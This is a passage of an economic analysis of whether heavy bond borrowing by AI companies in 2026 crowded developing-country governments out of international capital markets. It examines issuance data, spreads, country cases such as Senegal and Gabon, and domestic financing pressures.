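Banks and international institutions have also mostly avoided estimating the size of the effect. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *View from the markets* (August 2026) names company bond sales and a higher term premium as more likely causes of the rise in yields than inflation or worries about government debt. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *AI and the global economy* (July 2026) describes AI investment as large and increasingly financed by debt, and warns that it makes the state of the economy harder for central banks to judge. Warsh's "partly" could mean an effect of 3 basis points or 30. The Fed's internal task force on AI is due to report by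 the end of the year, and its report may be more precise.

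## Whether developing countries have lost access to capital

Emerging-market governments raised $45 billion from international bonds between 1 July and mid-October 2026, about half of the $91 billion they raised in the same period of 2025. Amazon and Alphabet alone sold about $70 billion of bonds over those months in 2026, according to 金融界. Bank of America strategists argued in October that technology companies borrowing for AI were competing with governments for capital, making it more expensive for developing countries to borrow.

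By then, the average yield on emerging economies' dollar bonds had risen almost one percentage point since mid-year, to its highest since April 2025. Merveille Paja, who covers the government debt of Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa for the bank, warned that the rise could cause trouble for governments that need to replace maturing bonds, Sina Finance reported. The strategists blamed AI only in part, because geopolitical worries, expensive oil and higher central bank rates were already pushing yields up.

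Some versions of the story contain sums ten times too large. The Russian newspaper Vek reported in *ИИ-бум вытесняет развивающиеся страны с рынков капитала* (2026) that Amazon and Alphabet had sold about $700 billion of bonds and emerging-market governments $450 billion. Neither figure is possible, because all the hyperscalers and data-centre developers together had sold less than $370 billion by late October, and JPMorgan expected emerging-market governments to sell a record $240 billion in the whole of 2025. The mistake probably arose in translation from Chinese reports, where large sums are given in units of 100 million and $45 billion appears as 450.

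### Which governments sold fewer bonds

Countries with investment-grade ratings sold $29 billion, 56 percent less than a year earlier. The sales of riskier countries follow by subtraction.

| Governments | July to mid-October 2025 | July to mid-October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | About $66 billion | $29 billion | −56% |
| Below investment grade | About $25 billion | About $16 billion | −36% |
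| All | $91 billion | $45 billion | −51% |

Stronger borrowers account for $37 billion, or 80 percent, of the $46 billion drop. This fits poorly with the headline about the world's richest companies outbidding the poorest countries, because the poorest countries make up very little of these totals and the riskier borrowers cut back least.

Lower bond sales by investment-grade countries are easier to reconcile with the idea that hyperscalers' bonds compete with governments' bonds. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so if hyperscalers were taking buyers directly from governments, investment-grade countries should lose them first. But those countries are also the most able to stay out of the market when yields are high, so lower sales could mean either that investors turned them down or that they chose not to sell.

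The comparison with 2025 also exaggerates the drop. Reuters (2025) reported that Mexico had already sold a record $41.4 billion that year and that Saudi borrowers, including companies, would probably raise about $60 billion. If emerging-market governments had spread JPMorgan's $240 billion evenly over 2025, they would have sold about $69 billion between 1 July and 13 October, but they sold $91 billion. So roughly half of the fall reflects an unusually busy period in 2025, assuming that JPMorgan counts the same governments. The other half is a real decline, to about a third below the average pace for 2025, which was a record year.

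A few large borrowers can change these totals substantially. Two of the riskier governments, Angola and Kenya, raised $1.75 billion and $1.5 billion respectively in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Troubled Nations Return to Debt Markets Amid Yield Hunt* (2025). If both deals fell within the comparison period and neither country sold bonds in the same weeks of 2026, that alone would account for more than a third of the fall among riskier governments.

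### Whether they borrowed early, waited or were refused

Many governments had good reason to borrow before the summer. At the end of 2025 the spread on emerging-market government bonds was the lowest in a decade, and in January 2026 emerging-market borrowers sold a record amount of bonds, according to Aberdeen Investments' *January 2026 EMD outlook* (2026). A finance ministry that raised most of its money for the year in January could easily go without borrowing in the autumn.

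Early borrowing is probably only part of the explanation, because bankers seem to have expected plenty of bond sales in September. GlobalCapital's *EM bond surge in September at risk*, apparently from the summer of 2026, described a market in good shape that could suffer if the war dragged on and inflation returned. Yields then rose sharply, and some governments that had planned to sell in September presumably decided to wait.

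It can make sense for a government to delay selling dollar bonds even if it has to borrow at a higher rate in the meantime. Suppose it needs $1 billion, and the yield on its ten-year dollar bonds has risen from 7 to 8 percent. Selling now costs it an extra $10 million a year, or $100 million over the life of the bond. Borrowing at home for a year at 11 percent instead costs $30 million more than a year's interest on the 8 percent bond. Leaving exchange rates aside, waiting saves money on average if yields have a better than 30 percent chance of returning to 7 percent and otherwise stay at 8. A government that thinks yields are as likely to rise to 9 percent as to fall to 7 should sell now.

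Governments may also have sold local-currency bonds instead. Bonds sold at home don't count as international issuance, even when foreigners buy them. International Banker's *Do Investors Need to Rethink Their Assessments of Emerging-Market Risk?* (2026), from late November, described investors going back to emerging markets, especially local-currency bonds, after strong returns. Investment-grade countries mostly have larger domestic markets, which would help explain why their dollar sales fell most.

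When a country sells fewer bonds, the spread it pays helps show whether investors have lost interest or the country has chosen to sell less. The spread widens if investors have lost interest. If the country has chosen to sell less, the spread stays the same or narrows, because the same investors are competing for fewer bonds.

On 13 October, the day the Bank of America story appeared, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote for the IMF that emerging and developing economies' yields had risen but that their spreads over advanced economies remained "fairly compressed". This suggests that most countries chose to sell fewer bonds rather than losing access to capital. But spreads could also have held steady if some investors moved to AI bonds and governments cut their bond sales enough to offset the lost demand.

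The totals are also gross, meaning that repayments are not subtracted. A country that repays a $1 billion bond and sells no new ones has lost $1 billion of foreign funding and must find the dollars elsewhere, usually in its reserves. It may manage this once or twice without its bond prices showing distress. Paja's worry about refinancing is reasonable even if governments chose to sell fewer bonds, because a government can delay new borrowing for longer than it can delay a repayment.

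### What narrow spreads mean for the argument

Most of the rise in emerging-market yields seems to have come from higher Treasury yields. The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.4 percent in April and, according to Vek, reached 5.3 percent in October, the highest since 2002. Vek is not the most reliable source for numbers, but a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in 华尔街见闻's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026) also puts some Treasury yields at their highest since 2002. If a quarter of a point of that rise came before July, the rest of it accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in emerging-market yields, and wider spreads account for the remaining third, around 0.3 points. Spreads had been at their narrowest in a decade, so they would still be low after widening by that much.

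So the October evidence fits a rise in yields for everyone much better than it fits investors turning against weak borrowers. It doesn't show how much of the benchmark's rise is due to AI. Under the CBO's rule, five years of AI borrowing would raise yields by 13 basis points, which would add about $59 million a year to the interest on the $45 billion of bonds. The full percentage point adds $450 million a year.

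AMRO, which monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, studied 14 hyperscaler bond sales and found that the ten-year Treasury yield rose 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. It sees possible spillovers to its members, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). PIMCO found almost no effect in its six cases, so the two studies disagree about whether there is an effect on Treasuries that could spread to developing countries.

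Narrow spreads may partly reflect higher yields in rich countries rather than confidence in poor ones. A September column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) suggested that AI investment could be raising interest rates mainly in a few rich economies, because investors expect most of the growth to occur there. In that case, a developing country's spread can narrow even as its borrowing costs rise.

Another reason for caution is that investors seem to judge countries against each other. An IMF working paper on 83 emerging economies from 1993 to 2024 found that a country's debt relative to its peers' median helps explain its spread, as reported in EconoTimes' *Authors of IMF Working Paper Find Peer Debt Helps Explain Emerging-Market Spreads* (2026). When higher interest bills raise every country's debt together, no country looks worse than its peers, and spreads may stay narrow while all of them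 get closer to trouble.

An average spread also hides the countries most likely to lose access. If a country makes up 1 percent of an index and its spread widens by 500 basis points, the average rises by only 5 basis points.

### Where AI borrowers could outbid a frontier economy

Frontier economies are more likely to compete for investors' money with data-centre developers than with Alphabet. 华尔街见闻 reports that in late October some American developers were paying up to 7.2 percent on investment-grade project bonds. Vek puts ten-year yields for low-rated countries at close to 9 percent.

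An investor who buys the country's bond instead of the developer's earns an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. If a default would cost 60 cents on the dollar, that extra income covers the expected loss only as long as the chance of default is below 3 percent a year. Compared with a Treasury at 5.3 percent, the same country offers 3.7 points more, enough to cover a default risk of about 6 percent. For investors who can hold either kind of bond, the 7.2 percent alternative has halved the risk they should be willing to take on the country. (This treats the developer's bond as perfectly safe, which it isn't.)

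If many investors had reasoned like this, the riskier governments' bond sales should have fallen the most and their spreads should have widened. But their sales fell less than those of the stronger governments. Investors were also becoming warier of the riskiest AI borrowers. In October the bonds of CoreWeave, a junk-rated company that rents out computing power, fell sharply because of its growing debts.

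The timing of bond sales in 2025 is also evidence against the idea that AI companies outbid developing countries. AI companies began to sell bonds much faster that autumn, just as Angola and Kenya were returning to the market and emerging-market spreads were reaching their ten-year low. Investors evidently did not have to choose between the two kinds of bond when they felt confident. AI borrowing has grown a great deal since then, so this doesn't prove the same is true in 2026.

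### Gabon, Senegal and Ethiopia

Gabon and Senegal faced the same Treasury yields and the same heavy issuance of hyperscaler bonds in 2026, but investors treated them very differently. By mid-August, Gabon's dollar bonds had returned 19.5 percent for the year, after an IMF-backed audit reduced the estimate of its debt, while Senegal's spread had widened to 1,541 basis points. Both figures come from Ncube (2026), *Gabon's Bonds Beat the Emerging World as an Audit Shrinks Its Debt*.

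With Treasury yields at about 5 percent, a spread of 1,541 basis points means Senegal would pay roughly 20 percent interest, or $200 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed. No finance ministry can afford that for long, so Senegal had in practice lost access to the dollar bond market. Its trouble began domestically in 2024, when a new government revealed that its predecessor had under-reported the country's debt, and investors have doubted Senegal's ability to pay ever since.

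The two countries make a fairly good comparison because both are in French-speaking Africa and both use a currency pegged to the euro. They diverged because news about their own debts was better than investors had feared in one country and worse in the other. Higher global yields make debt problems like Senegal's harder to fix, but Senegal's yield would still have been about 20 percent without any of the increase that anyone has attributed to AI.

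The high return on Gabon's bonds does not prove that the government could sell new ones cheaply. Returns of that size usually come from bonds that were trading at a deep discount. An investor who buys a bond for $75, collects $4.50 of interest and sees the price recover to $85 has earned 19 percent, even though the bond still trades well below the $100 the government owes.

Ethiopia lost access to capital before AI companies' bond sales boomed. It defaulted on its only international bond, worth $1 billion, in December 2023, and the five largest hyperscalers sold only about $20 billion of bonds in 2024. A country in default has to offer its creditors a new bond on easier terms in exchange for the old one, and investors will rarely lend to it again until that exchange is settled. In October 2026, Ethiopia was the only country in a global progress report whose exchange was still pending (Ncube,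 2026, *Ethiopia Bond Exchange Trails 4 Peers*). AI borrowing can't have caused the default, but it could affect the terms on which Ethiopia eventually borrows from investors again.

### Who lends to the poorest countries

Many of the poorest countries sell few or no international bonds. They borrow mainly from official lenders such as the World Bank, regional development banks, the IMF and foreign governments, with China among the largest. Much of this lending is concessional, meaning its terms are easier than the market would offer. The World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, lends for decades at little or no interest and also gives grants.

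Such a country does not compete directly with Alphabet for capital. If it borrows $100 million at 1 percent from an official lender, it pays $1 million a year in interest whatever happens to the Treasury yield. A frontier economy that sells a $100 million bond at 9 percent pays $9 million a year, or $10 million if the yield rises by a point before the sale. The direct competition Subacchi describes is therefore between AI companies and middle-income or frontier economies, so the newspaper's summary is wrong to refer to "the world's poorest countries."

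Higher interest rates can still reach the poorest countries indirectly:

- Not all official loans are cheap or fixed. The World Bank charges middle-income countries a floating rate, and so do many other official lenders. If AI investment leads the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher, these countries pay more on loans they already have.
- The International Development Association sells bonds of its own to supplement what donors give. When yields rise, each dollar it raises this way supports slightly less cheap lending.
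- Donor governments have interest bills too. Yicai reports that French interest payments are likely to rise from €79 billion to €91 billion in 2027. Foreign aid is an easy thing to cut in a budget like that, because the people who lose out don't vote in France.

Cuts in grants could matter most. A poor country that loses $100 million in grants loses the full amount, while an extra 13 basis points of interest on $100 million of bonds costs it $130,000 a year. But France's deficit and divided parliament affect its interest bill far more than AI does.

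### The squeeze at home

To see how the domestic half of Subacchi's "double squeeze" works, suppose a government has a $500 million bond falling due and decides that replacing it with another dollar bond would cost too much.

1. It sells $500 million worth of local-currency bonds to domestic banks.
2. It exchanges the money for dollars and repays the foreign bondholders. Either the currency weakens, or the central bank supplies the dollars and its reserves shrink.
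3. The banks now hold more government debt and have less to lend to local firms.
4. If the currency has weakened, imports cost more and inflation rises. The central bank may then raise its rate, which makes loans more expensive for everyone.

The third step depends heavily on what the government borrows for. When it borrows from local banks to pay teachers, the teachers deposit their salaries and the banks get the money back, but when it borrows to repay foreigners, the money leaves the country. If banks have lent 60 billion pesos to firms and households and the government borrows 6 billion from them to pay off a foreign bond, private credit may have to fall by 10 percent unless the central bank intervenes.

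A weaker currency also makes the remaining dollar debt harder to repay, because the government collects taxes in its own currency. A government that owes $10 billion owes 1 trillion pesos when a dollar costs 100 pesos. If the dollar rises to 110 pesos, it owes 1.1 trillion, even though it has borrowed nothing more.

Banks that hold a lot of government bonds are vulnerable to the government's financial problems. If a bank's government bonds are worth three times its capital and have a duration of four years, a one-percentage-point rise in yields cuts the value of the bonds by about 4 percent and the bank's capital by about 12 percent. The bank may then lend less just when firms need credit, and a government that has to rescue its banks ends up with more debt.

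In its October 2025 stability report, the IMF examined local bond markets in 56 emerging and developing economies, 37 of them frontier markets. The stronger countries had found enough domestic buyers to borrow in their own currency, while weaker ones still depended on foreign-currency or short-term debt. The double squeeze is therefore mostly a danger for the weaker countries. Mexico can replace a dollar bond with a long-term peso bond and wait for better conditions, but a frontier government may be able to sell its banks only one-year bills, which it must renew every year at whatever rate the banks demand. The IMF also found growing ties between banks and government debt.

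Subacchi's claim that domestic financing costs rise "in step" with foreign ones is too strong as a general rule, because they need not do so in a country with plenty of domestic savers and a central bank that investors trust. Renewed demand for local-currency bonds in November also eased the pressure in the countries that foreign investors favour, though those who came for high returns may leave as quickly as they arrived. The fall in international bond sales shows only the first step. Evidence that the squeeze has started would also need to show banks' holdings of government bonds rising and private credit slowing in the same countries that stopped selling bonds abroad.

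Slater, a senior economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, told Yicai that in economies with little to gain from the AI boom, its negative spillovers could offset much of the growth it brings.

### Interest bills and buffers

The median developing country now spends about 9.5 percent of government revenue on interest, according to a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report that Vek describes. This is the highest share in 25 years and more than three times the share in high-income countries. It is this high because governments owe more and have for years been replacing cheap old loans with more expensive ones. Vek's introduction wrongly calls it a 25-year high in borrowing costs, but dollar bond yields were at their highest in only 18 months.

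Half of developing countries spend more than 9.5 percent of their revenue on interest. The American federal government spends about 19 percent, but it borrows in its own currency. A country that owes dollars and collects taxes in shillings has to earn or borrow the dollars, so it can have trouble paying its debts at a far lower share.

A hypothetical country has debt of 60 percent of GDP, a fifth of it in dollar bonds, and revenue of 25 percent of GDP. It spends 9.5 percent of that revenue on interest. To show how sensitive this share is to interest rates, the table gives its value after rates rise and the country has refinanced the affected debt.

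| Lasting rise in rates | If only dollar bonds are affected | If all debt is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 basis points | 9.6% of revenue | 9.8% of revenue |
| 1 percentage point | 10.0% of revenue | 11.9% of revenue |

The damage depends far more on whether higher rates spread to domestic debt than on the dollar bonds themselves, which supports Subacchi's emphasis on the double squeeze. An AI effect of 13 basis points would do this country little harm whether or not it spread. The full percentage point, if it spread to all the country's debt, would eventually take another 2.4 percent of revenue away from other spending, such as schools and clinics.

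UNDP's administrator, Alexander De Croo, said these governments face an impossible choice between reducing support for their poorest citizens and putting their whole development agenda at risk. UNDP estimates that about 130 million people would fall into poverty in 2026 if governments let consumers bear the full rise in energy and food prices. Many governments are therefore under pressure to spend more on subsidies while their interest bills grow. UNDP wants richer countries and international lenders to provide more affordable finance.

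Vamvakidis and Wu instead advise rebuilding buffers "while financial conditions remain accommodative". Buffers are mainly foreign reserves and room in the budget to borrow, which a country can fall back on when lenders stop lending. Recent shocks have used up much of them. The wording implies that in October the IMF still thought most developing countries could borrow on tolerable terms, but wasn't sure this would last.

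Rebuilding reserves is expensive for a government that has to borrow at high yields. A government that borrows $1 billion at 8 percent and keeps it in US Treasuries at 5 percent pays a net $30 million a year for the protection reserves provide. Mexico can afford that, but Senegal, borrowing at 20 percent, would pay $150 million a year.
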